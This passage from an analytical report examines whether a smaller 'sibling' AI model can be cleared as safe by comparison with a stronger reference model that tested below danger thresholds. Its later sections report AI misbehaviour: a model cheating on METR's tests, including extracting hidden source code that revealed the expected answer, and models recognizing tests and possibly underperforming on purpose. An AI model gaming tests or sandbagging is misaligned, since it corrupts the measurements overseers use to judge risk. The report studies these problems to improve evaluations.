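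### Where the uncertainty comes from

Under-elicitation is the largest uncertainty in the example, and it is hard to estimate. To show that a model lacks an ability, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends fine-tuning it on human demonstrations of the relevant tasks. If the model still fails the tasks, that is strong evidence but not proof, because the demonstrations may be too few or may teach a method that doesn't suit the model when another would have worked.

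The right allowance also depends on who might misuse the model. According to Goemans and colleagues, modest elicitation may be enough when the concern is an unsophisticated attacker. But a government might fine-tune a model on a private database of software flaws that the evaluators don't have.

Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction in its framework. It warns that other actors may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than the company's evaluators do, so the evaluations need to be conservative. AI research is an exception, because the company doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google to speed up that work. U can therefore be smaller in the inequality for AI research than for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

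The error in the comparison, E, includes more than statistical noise. Evaluators may spend weeks refining prompts and tools for the flagship and then reuse them on a sibling that would do better with different ones. Part of the measured gap would then come from the prompts and tools. If the developer compared the models only on general benchmarks, E must also cover the possibility that those benchmarks track the dangerous capability poorly.

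The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to allow for measurement errors and gaps in their knowledge of the reference model by including "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The companies have to work out how wide the margin should be.

The margin must also last. Clymer and colleagues require a developer to argue that a model will remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even as users modify it and build better software around it. In the worked example, the gains from such changes would have to stay within the remaining 6 points.

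Developers can't yet fill in all these numbers, because they have no common scale for test scores and thresholds. For example, nobody can convert Gemini 3 Pro's results on hacking challenges into a distance from the cyber CCL. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task, to see how close they get to completing the full task. Goemans and colleagues state the threshold in their own template in words, arguing that a number would imply more rigor than the field can deliver.

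Invented figures would mislead, but the inequality is useful even without exact ones because it shows which claims a developer has left out. A developer that describes a sibling only as "less capable" has estimated D, but has given no reason to think that the reference model was far enough below the threshold or that the developer's tests were good enough to show this.

### Why a chain of comparisons is weaker than one

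Suppose a developer treats any gain of up to 4 points as "not material" and compares each update with the model before it. Three updates that each add 4 points would all pass, even though together they add 12. If the original model's true capability was 52, the highest value in the worked example, the updates would be at 56, 60 and 64. The developer would have released one model at the threshold of 60 and another above it without fully assessing either.

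If the developer had compared each update with the last fully assessed model, the second update would have shown an 8-point gain and triggered a full assessment. Google uses this baseline for later versions of a model, and Anthropic used it under version 2.2 of its policy.

Errors accumulate in the same way. If each comparison can be off by 5 points, a chain of three can be off by 15, while a direct comparison between the first and last models can be off by only 5. A direct comparison requires running both models on the same tests. When a developer retires old benchmarks, it may have to compare a new model with an old reference through an intermediate model, which adds error again.

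A fixed allowance can be too generous even for a single step. With the earlier numbers and an error of 5, a first gain of 4 points gives 42 + 10 + 4 + 5 = 61, which is over the threshold. The same allowance would be needlessly strict for a reference model that scored 10. A developer should therefore derive the allowance from the remaining margin, separately for each domain.

### Weaker overall but stronger where it matters

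A claim that one model is "less capable" than another usually rests on an average or a general impression across many tasks. The argument needs a claim about one domain. These invented scores show how the two can come apart:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80 | 76 | 42 | 66 |
| Sibling | 68 | 64 | 51 | 61 |

The sibling is 5 points weaker than the reference model on average but 9 points stronger in biology. If the evaluators may have missed 10 points of the reference model's ability, the upper bound for the sibling in biology is 42 + 10 + 9 = 61, before adding any error. A developer could produce such a sibling by giving the smaller model extra training in biology.

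Within a single domain, too, a model with a lower average score can reach a CCL that a model with a higher average does not. A CCL is a minimal set of capabilities, so a model with one serious gap may fall short however good it is at everything else. Suppose an attack requires a score of at least 60 in both planning and troubleshooting. The reference model scores 85 in planning and 45 in troubleshooting, so it can't support the attack even though its average is 65. The sibling scores 62 and 61, so it meets both requirements even though its average is only 61.5.

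The developer therefore has to show that the sibling is no better at any ability an attacker would need, or that any gain is too small to matter. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* is closer to this standard than a general ranking is, because it compares the models on one risk at a time. The sibling's scores must not exceed the reference model's on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible error and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. How often real model families behave like the ones in these examples is an empirical question.

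### When the reference model is above the threshold

A reference model's result can clear a weaker sibling only if the reference model is below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60. If the reference model is below 60, any weaker sibling is too. If the reference model is at 70, a weaker sibling could be at 65 or at 40, so the result doesn't show whether the sibling is below the threshold.

The inference does work in the opposite direction. If the weaker model tests above the threshold, the stronger one must be above it too. A cheap test of a small model can therefore expose a mistake in the assessment of a large one, provided the small model is weaker in that domain.

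A measured difference between two models, unlike a ranking alone, could clear the weaker sibling, but only if the developer also knows an upper limit on the reference model's capability. If the reference model were certainly no higher than 75 and the sibling were at least 20 points weaker, the sibling could be no higher than 55. Astra's perfect score on a public hacking test, for example, doesn't provide such a limit, because it is consistent with any level of ability above what the test can measure.

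Once a flagship model crosses a threshold, the developer can no longer use its result to show that the rest of the family is below that threshold. The developer then has to test those models, find an older reference model that was below the threshold, or stop claiming that the other models lack the capability and rely on safeguards instead.

Relying on safeguards requires a different argument. Under the Code, a "safe reference model" is one whose risks the developer has found acceptable given its safeguards, so it may well have dangerous capabilities. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three Claude models, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once. The company demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet.

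That example depends largely on the models having "similar safeguards". If Opus is at 70 behind a strict filter and Sonnet is at 65 behind a loose one, Sonnet may be the more dangerous product even though it is the weaker model. The company would need evidence that the safeguards work on Sonnet, which a comparison of capabilities can't provide.

### How this relates to inability arguments

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aviation also write safety cases, and such a case need not rest on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make about AI into four kinds:

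- **Inability:** the system couldn't cause a catastrophe even without any restrictions.
- **Control:** it couldn't do so given the restrictions in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could, but it reliably behaves well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

A developer that clears a model because a stronger related model is below a threshold is making an inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to show that their systems couldn't cause catastrophic harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched an inability argument that sets capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them.

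In the standard structure that Clymer and colleagues describe, experts first work out how someone could cause harm with the model. They then design safer "proxy tasks" that the model would have to master before it could help cause that harm, and show that it fails them even after fine-tuning. The developer must also argue that the fine-tuning was effective, that the model will stay incapable while in use, and that the experts are about as inventive as real attackers. These claims all concern a single model, so a developer that relies on a reference model must add a claim about how its own model differs from the reference.

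Goemans and colleagues call this kind of step a "substitution". The writer of a safety case replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and must justify the similarity. In their example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model failed a set of vulnerability tests". A developer that clears a sibling on the reference model's test results makes two substitutions, from real attacks to tests and from the sibling to the reference model, and must justify both.

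They also recommend listing "defeaters", the specific ways an argument might fail. They give the example that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. A developer comparing sibling models could also choose benchmarks on which the new model trails the old one. To check for sudden jumps in ability, they suggest looking at how performance has changed with size across a model family. A steady trend would be some evidence that a sibling has no unexpected abilities, but it can't rule out a gain from unusual training.

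Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Probabilities matter more as premises are added, because the doubts can add up. If a developer is 95% confident in each of the four premises, confidence that the whole argument is sound could be as low as 80%. With 99% confidence in each, it would be at least 96%. These figures don't measure the chance that the model is dangerous, because a sibling can be below the threshold even when the reasoning was faulty.

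*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) uses the category "intrinsic" both for arguments that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and for arguments that it has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. These need to stay separate when one model's result is used to cover a related model. A finding that a strong model lacks an ability supports the same finding for a weaker one, but a strong model's refusals give little assurance about a model that was trained differently.

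Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong but poorly suited to very capable systems, because a model that can do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous capabilities. The sibling argument has the same limit. Developers will no longer be able to use it in a given domain once their flagship model crosses that domain's threshold.

### A parallel in medical devices

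US medical device regulators have relied on comparisons between products for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a new device without a full approval process. The device must be "substantially equivalent" to an existing reference device, called a predicate, according to a report from the US National Academies.

A manufacturer that changes a cleared medical device faces much the same question as an AI developer that updates a model. According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the manufacturer must file a new submission if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The manufacturer assesses this first. The agency admits that it and manufacturers have sometimes interpreted "significant" and "major" differently, even with a regulation to refer to. Google's term "material" is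 open to the same dispute, which Google alone resolves.

The FDA also tells manufacturers to look for unintended effects, such as changes to a device's materials caused by a new sterilization method. An AI developer could similarly test whether an update meant to improve a model's coding has also made it better at hacking.

In an older notice, the FDA told manufacturers that they could make several changes to a device without a submission, but had to compare it each time with the version the FDA had most recently cleared. RegDesk's summary of the current guidance still lists the cumulative effect of changes among the guidance's principles. However, FDA clearance is also based on a comparison, so small differences could still build up from one clearance to the next. Google's rule is stricter in this respect because its baseline is a model that has had a full assessment.

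When a medical device is cleared by comparison with a faulty reference product, or predicate, it may share the predicate's defects. A study reported by MedTech Dive found 6.4 times the risk of a Class I recall, the most serious kind, among devices whose predicates had been subject to one. Defects carrying over from predicates could explain this pattern, but some types of device are also riskier than others, and a risky new device will often have a risky predicate.

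*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, found that recalls were somewhat less likely when the newest predicate was older. A one-standard-deviation increase in that predicate's age was associated with a recall probability 0.78 percentage points lower, a relative decrease of 6.8%. One possible reason is that faults in an older device have had more time to come to light. AI developers rarely have that much time. When Google relied on Gemini 3.7 Flash to clear 3.8 Flash, the model card for 3.7 Flash was 20 days old.

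## Is a model that is weaker overall also weaker in dangerous domains?

Across a wide range of models, a model that is weaker overall is usually weaker in dangerous domains too. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including tests of hazardous knowledge. But when a developer clears a sibling of a model it has already evaluated, the two are often similar in overall ability. General ability predicts which model is weaker in a dangerous domain much less reliably when the models are close than when they are far apart.

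### How researchers extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table of scores, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They standardize each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread, so that every benchmark counts equally. They then find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component. If this component captures most of the variation in the table, one number per model summarizes the scores well.

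Suppose the table has only two benchmarks, coding and biology, with a correlation of 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Each standardized column has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The first component is the sum of the two scores divided by √2, and its variance is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, or 90% of the total. The other 10% comes from the difference between the two scores. If two models have almost the same sum, this difference determines which is better at biology.

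If K benchmarks all correlate equally at r, the first principal component explains (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 across 26 chat models. For these values the formula gives 70%, close to the 70.8% the researchers found.

Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each benchmark and keeps only what the benchmarks share. Kearns (2026) prefers it in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* because principal components mix shared and benchmark-specific variation, which can make a capability estimate depend too much on which benchmarks were used.

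### How much one factor explains

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed 77 base (pretrained) models. One principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in their scores across eight benchmarks, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

Three studies update this work with newer models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, the company behind the Intelligence Index. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) used that company's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected published scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025.

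| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ren and colleagues, base models | 27 | 12 | 78.3% |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 (counting each reasoning setting separately) | 12 | 79.4% |

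The highest figure comes from the smallest table, which has only five benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a lower figure in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component accounts for about half of the variation. That analysis left out benchmarks created before 2023 and included tests of vision and computer use, so it probably covered a narrower range of models on a wider range of tasks.

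Some researchers doubt that one factor is enough. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The three related differently to model size and fine-tuning, and the researchers warned that improving one ability might impair another. The number of factors found depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding which to keep, so this result conflicts less with the table than it seems to.

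### From general ability to dangerous ability

Most of these benchmarks test school subjects, coding and office work. Ren and colleagues also compared each chat model's general score with its score on WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons or attacking computers. The rank correlations were 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (They report these as negative because they count hazardous knowledge as a worse score.) The general benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.675 on average, so general ability predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as it predicts any other skill.

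This result is limited because WMDP tests only knowledge, not planning or troubleshooting. The models also ranged from a tiny Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest open models of its time, and almost any test would rank those two correctly.

Evidence on longer tasks comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted

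predicted score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, they found the values that fit best.

They then compared the capability values with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The capability values explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. A developer that screens sibling models on general ability therefore does better with a broad index than with one benchmark. The finding is most relevant to AI research, because the thresholds in that domain concern long, independent work.

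There is less evidence about cyberattacks. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. It also warns that a highly specialized model may score low on the general index but be very capable in its own domain.

### Why a high correlation says little about close siblings

Benchmark scores can correlate strongly across models released years apart but only weakly among models released around the same time. Release date matters here much as age does for children. Height and reading ability correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age, but in a single class the taller child is barely more likely to be the better reader. As Epoch AI points out, METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that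 far apart would rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

Zhu found that release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on the general factor. After he removed the trend over time from every benchmark, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a small rise to a drop of 33 percentage points. When he counted each model once instead of once per reasoning setting, the drop was 24 percentage points. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size on older open models, and the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

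The effect of a narrow range can also be calculated. Suppose general ability and ability in one domain correlate at 0.9 across all models, with both on a scale where the standard deviation is 1. General ability then explains 0.9² = 0.81 of the variance in the domain, and 0.19 is specific to the domain. Now take a group of similar models whose general ability varies only half as much, so that its variance is 0.25. The domain-specific part is still 0.19, and the correlation within the group is

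(0.9 × 0.5) / √(0.81 × 0.25 + 0.19) ≈ 0.72.

If general ability varies only a third as much within a group of models as in the full population, that narrower range alone lowers the correlation to about 0.57.

Krakauer's results fit this pattern. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024. He attributes the fall to reasoning models, which improved much more at some tasks than at others. With only four models, however, the lower figure could easily be due to chance.

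### Specialization and reversals

Some of the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained is systematic. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component. Models that score high on it do relatively well on computer-use and office-agent tasks and relatively poorly on vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding. Similarly, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that uses images, than their statistical model predicted. They add that models from the same developer may also specialize differently.

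Reversals between models from different developers are easy to find. In Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna beat Flash on all three coding benchmarks and led by 67% to 49% on long software projects, but it scored 47.6% on the machine-learning benchmark MLE-Bench, where Flash scored 63.9%. Grok 4.5 also beat Flash on all three coding benchmarks but scored only 43.2% on MLE-Bench. Even though coding is close to machine-learning engineering, a ranking based on coding would have wrongly placed Flash below both models on MLE-Bench.

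The results in biology are more mixed. In Google DeepMind's August card, Claude Sonnet 5 scores 55 on the Artificial Analysis index and Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 52, but Flash scores higher on the bioinformatics problems that people find difficult (41.2% to 34.1%). Sonnet scores higher on the easier problems and on LABBench2, so the general ranking holds for two of the three biology scores. Google chose which benchmarks to report, and a rival's model may not have been tested under its best conditions.

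Within the Gemini family, 3.6 Flash leads 3.1 Pro on MLE-Bench, a reversal in a domain that Google's framework covers. Smaller OpenAI models have also caught up with larger ones in general ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o3-mini at high reasoning effort was level with the older and larger o1 (2.29 to 2.28), and GPT-4o-mini was slightly above the original GPT-4 (1.66 to 1.60). These two OpenAI cases show that size is a poor guide to overall ability when the smaller model is newer. They don't show a smaller model ahead in a dangerous domain while behind elsewhere, because the scale measures only overall ability.

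How common reversals are among siblings depends on why a general factor exists. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers pay to improve all of them at once. Benchmark data look much the same in both. If the deep account is right, a sibling that is clearly weaker in general is also weaker at virology, but under the contingent account this is true only if its developer spent less on virology or something close to it. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent account, and the heavy spending on specialized training data somewhat stronger evidence.

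### How a weaker sibling can get ahead

Extra training in a dangerous domain is the most direct way for a model that is weaker overall to surpass a stronger one there. For example, training a cheap coding model on thousands of automatically graded programming exercises could make it better than the flagship at finding flaws in software.

A developer can also distill a small model from an unreleased successor to the flagship. The small model's ability then reflects the successor, while the safety argument still compares it with the older model. A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February 2026, and two later models beat that trend substantially. Google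 released Gemini 3.6 Flash five months after it published its assessment of 3.1 Pro, enough time for task length to double at that rate.

One of the two models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found it roughly seven months ahead of trend on about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's cyber index includes an early version of the model for which it has no general score, so its figures can't show whether that version's general ability was as far ahead of trend.

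Letting a model reason for longer when it is used can narrow or reverse a capability gap without any new training. Ho and colleagues rated Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22 when it could use up to 64,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for reasoning, and the newer, larger Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 with 16,000. Skill with tools can have a similar effect. A model that recovers well from failed commands can finish a hacking task that a more knowledgeable model from the same family leaves unfinished.

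Data filtering can leave a flagship model weaker than its smaller sibling in a dangerous domain, even if the sibling has gained no capability. Suppose a developer removes papers on dangerous viruses from the flagship's training data but trains the small model separately on an older, unfiltered collection. The flagship passes its biology evaluation because of the filter, and it stays ahead on every general benchmark because none of them covers those papers. The small model may still answer questions about the viruses more accurately. A developer that relies on the flagship's result for both models should confirm that the small model's training data was filtered in the same way.

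### A worked example with a correlation of 0.9

A correlation of 0.9 between general ability and ability in one domain is realistic, though perhaps slightly high. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual benchmarks, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96, but each benchmark was part of the index. Zhu ran a stricter test by predicting scores on four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from an average of the other benchmarks. The average explained 77% of the variation in scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88.

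Take a reference model and a sibling that is half a standard deviation weaker in general ability. The calculation has three steps:

1. On average, the sibling will trail in the domain by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 standard deviations.
2. Each model also has strengths and weaknesses specific to the domain, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The difference between two models has twice that variance, 0.38, and so a standard deviation of about 0.62.
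3. The sibling is ahead if this difference favors it by more than 0.45, which is 0.73 of its standard deviation. On a normal (bell-shaped) curve, that happens about 23% of the time.

A developer that inferred a model was weaker in the domain because it was weaker overall would be wrong in nearly one in four such cases. The table gives the chance of this error for other gaps and correlations.

| Gap in general ability (standard deviations) | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.9 |
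|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43% | 41% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 32% | 23% |
| 1 | 24% | 17% | 7% |
| 2 | 8% | 3% | 0.2% |

The calculation assumes that abilities are normally distributed, general scores are exact, and the two models' domain-specific strengths are unrelated. The last assumption is the least realistic for siblings, which share much of their data and training methods. If their domain-specific strengths correlate at 0.75, the weaker sibling's chance of being ahead in the domain falls from 23% to about 7%. But if the developer gives it extra training that raises its ability in the domain by 0.45 standard deviations, that chance rises to 50%, however similar the two models otherwise are.

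If the sibling has an independent 23% chance of being ahead in each of three domains, its chance of being ahead in at least one is 1 − 0.77³, or roughly 55%.

A sibling that is ahead of the reference model may still be within that model's safety margin. Among pairs like the example, the sibling would lead by more than half a standard deviation in about 6% of cases, and by more than one standard deviation in about 1%.

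### How wide a gap is enough?

Half a standard deviation is a wide gap between closely related models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the 17 well-known models they list, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, have a standard deviation of about 0.37. The next table expresses some gaps between OpenAI models in standard deviations and applies the same calculation, assuming a correlation of 0.9 and that the models' particular strengths are unrelated.

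| Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap (standard deviations) | Chance that the weaker one is ahead in a given domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | o4-mini | 0.1 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 0.3 | 33% |
| o1 | o1-mini | 0.3 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o-mini | 2.7 | Under 0.1% |

All the models except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini used high reasoning effort. These percentages are rough, and shared training would lower the first three. Still, a general ranking by itself can be only modestly better than chance at predicting whether a flagship or a smaller model from the same period is stronger in a given domain, though it is close to decisive for models two generations apart.

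We can confidently infer that a sibling model is weaker in a dangerous domain if it trails the reference model overall by two standard deviations or more, at the settings customers will use, and has had no special training in that domain. The inference was probably about this strong for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored about a third as high as 3.1 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam. A smaller gap can be enough for a quantized copy of the reference model, because the copy gets nearly all of its domain-specific strengths from the original.

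When the gap is around one standard deviation, the inference needs evidence from the domain itself, such as a low score for the sibling on an automated biology test or a reference model that was far below the threshold. When the gap is below half a standard deviation, the general ranking adds little, and the case depends almost entirely on tests in the domain and on how far the reference model was below the threshold. The inference is weakest for a sibling that is newer than its reference model and has extra training in coding or tool use, particularly in cybersecurity, which general indexes barely test.

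## What can go wrong even when the smaller model is weaker?

A developer may have good evidence that a sibling is weaker than its reference model in every dangerous domain and still be wrong to call the sibling safe. The tests may have understated what the reference model could do, or their results may have been out of date by the time the sibling was released. Some risks also depend on how a model behaves and how many people use it, which a capability ranking doesn't measure.

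### When the tests understate the reference model

A model's test score depends partly on the test conditions, including the harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its actions), the computation the model may use, and the number of attempts. Poor conditions can keep the score below what the model can do. The term U in the safety-margin inequality allows for this under-elicitation.

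GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by ARC Prize, show how large the shortfall can be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can build on its earlier work.

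The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. Scores in the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, while the lowest score in the Provider Adapter harness was 96.7%. An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have tried every effort level and still missed more than a third of what Astra could do.

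OpenAI had already complained about the Standard conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history raised the model's score on the public puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3%. Both settings are on in ChatGPT and Codex, so the original test understated the performance ordinary customers were getting. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra suggest that OpenAI was right about the settings.

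ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it treats every company's models alike. A developer comparing two sibling models also needs to test them under equal conditions. But to judge how close a model is to a threshold, the developer needs to test it under the conditions in which that model performs best, so one set of tests may not serve both purposes.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test anything dangerous, but the same problem occurs with cyberattacks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, evaluators raised the budget for each hacking task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The best models could then complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a skilled human 14 hours, up from about 2 hours. That sevenfold increase, or 2.8 doublings, equals about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had measured with the smaller budget.

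Evaluations with small token budgets miss the most worrying abilities first, because tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Attackers could easily afford such budgets. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

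More computation doesn't help equally everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than published evaluations typically use. The table shows the average gain from this increase.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Typical budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
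| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their typical budgets were already large. HealthBench scores rose almost not at all with a budget more than 600 times as large. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an exploit. U is therefore likely to be larger for hacking than for questions whose answers the model can't check.

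The gains also varied greatly across models, and newer models generally benefited more from large budgets. This matters when a sibling is newer than its reference model, as when Google relied on its 3.1 Pro results for the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash. On a small budget, the newer model may look weaker or only slightly stronger, even though it would be well ahead on the budget an attacker would use.

According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation made a larger difference than model version on certain agentic tasks. But evaluators don't always miss this much capability. When METR (2026) measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build around their models, did no better than METR's own scaffolds. A good general-purpose scaffold can therefore be enough for some models and tasks.

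### When evaluators can't agree on a score

Cheating can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. Sol exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

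| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the attempt as a success may overstate that ability. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

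That conclusion is plausible, but it gives little idea of how far below the threshold Sol was. Any argument from Sol to Terra and Luna, smaller models in the same family, would have the same uncertainty. If either was clearly weaker than Sol, it would probably be below Critical too, but nobody could use METR's figures to work out how much stronger an updated Terra could safely be.

Cheating can also distort the comparison between two models. If a flagship gets high scores on general benchmarks by cheating and its smaller sibling doesn't cheat, the capability gap between them will look larger than it is. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that undetected cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results. A developer that ranks its own models by benchmark scores has the same reason to review transcripts.

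### Refusals and models that recognize a test

A model that refuses to answer a dangerous question may get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The released version of gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do well at biology outscored the human expert baseline of about 20%.

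If a flagship model refuses more often than its smaller sibling, tests of the released versions could make the flagship look less capable than it is, and the developer could mistake its safeguards for a lack of dangerous knowledge. Developers can largely solve this problem by testing "helpful-only" versions, which they have trained not to refuse, but they need to do so for both models.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. A model that recognizes a test may behave more cautiously than usual or deliberately underperform. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in each of six models, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. The paper also describes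 an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Researchers disagree about how evaluation awareness changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that it grew steadily with size across four model families. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no general law. In some families the trend went up and down or reversed. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that models with fewer than 14 billion parameters mostly react to a prompt's format, such as its resemblance to a benchmark question, while the largest models it tested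 showed signs of responding to more than format.

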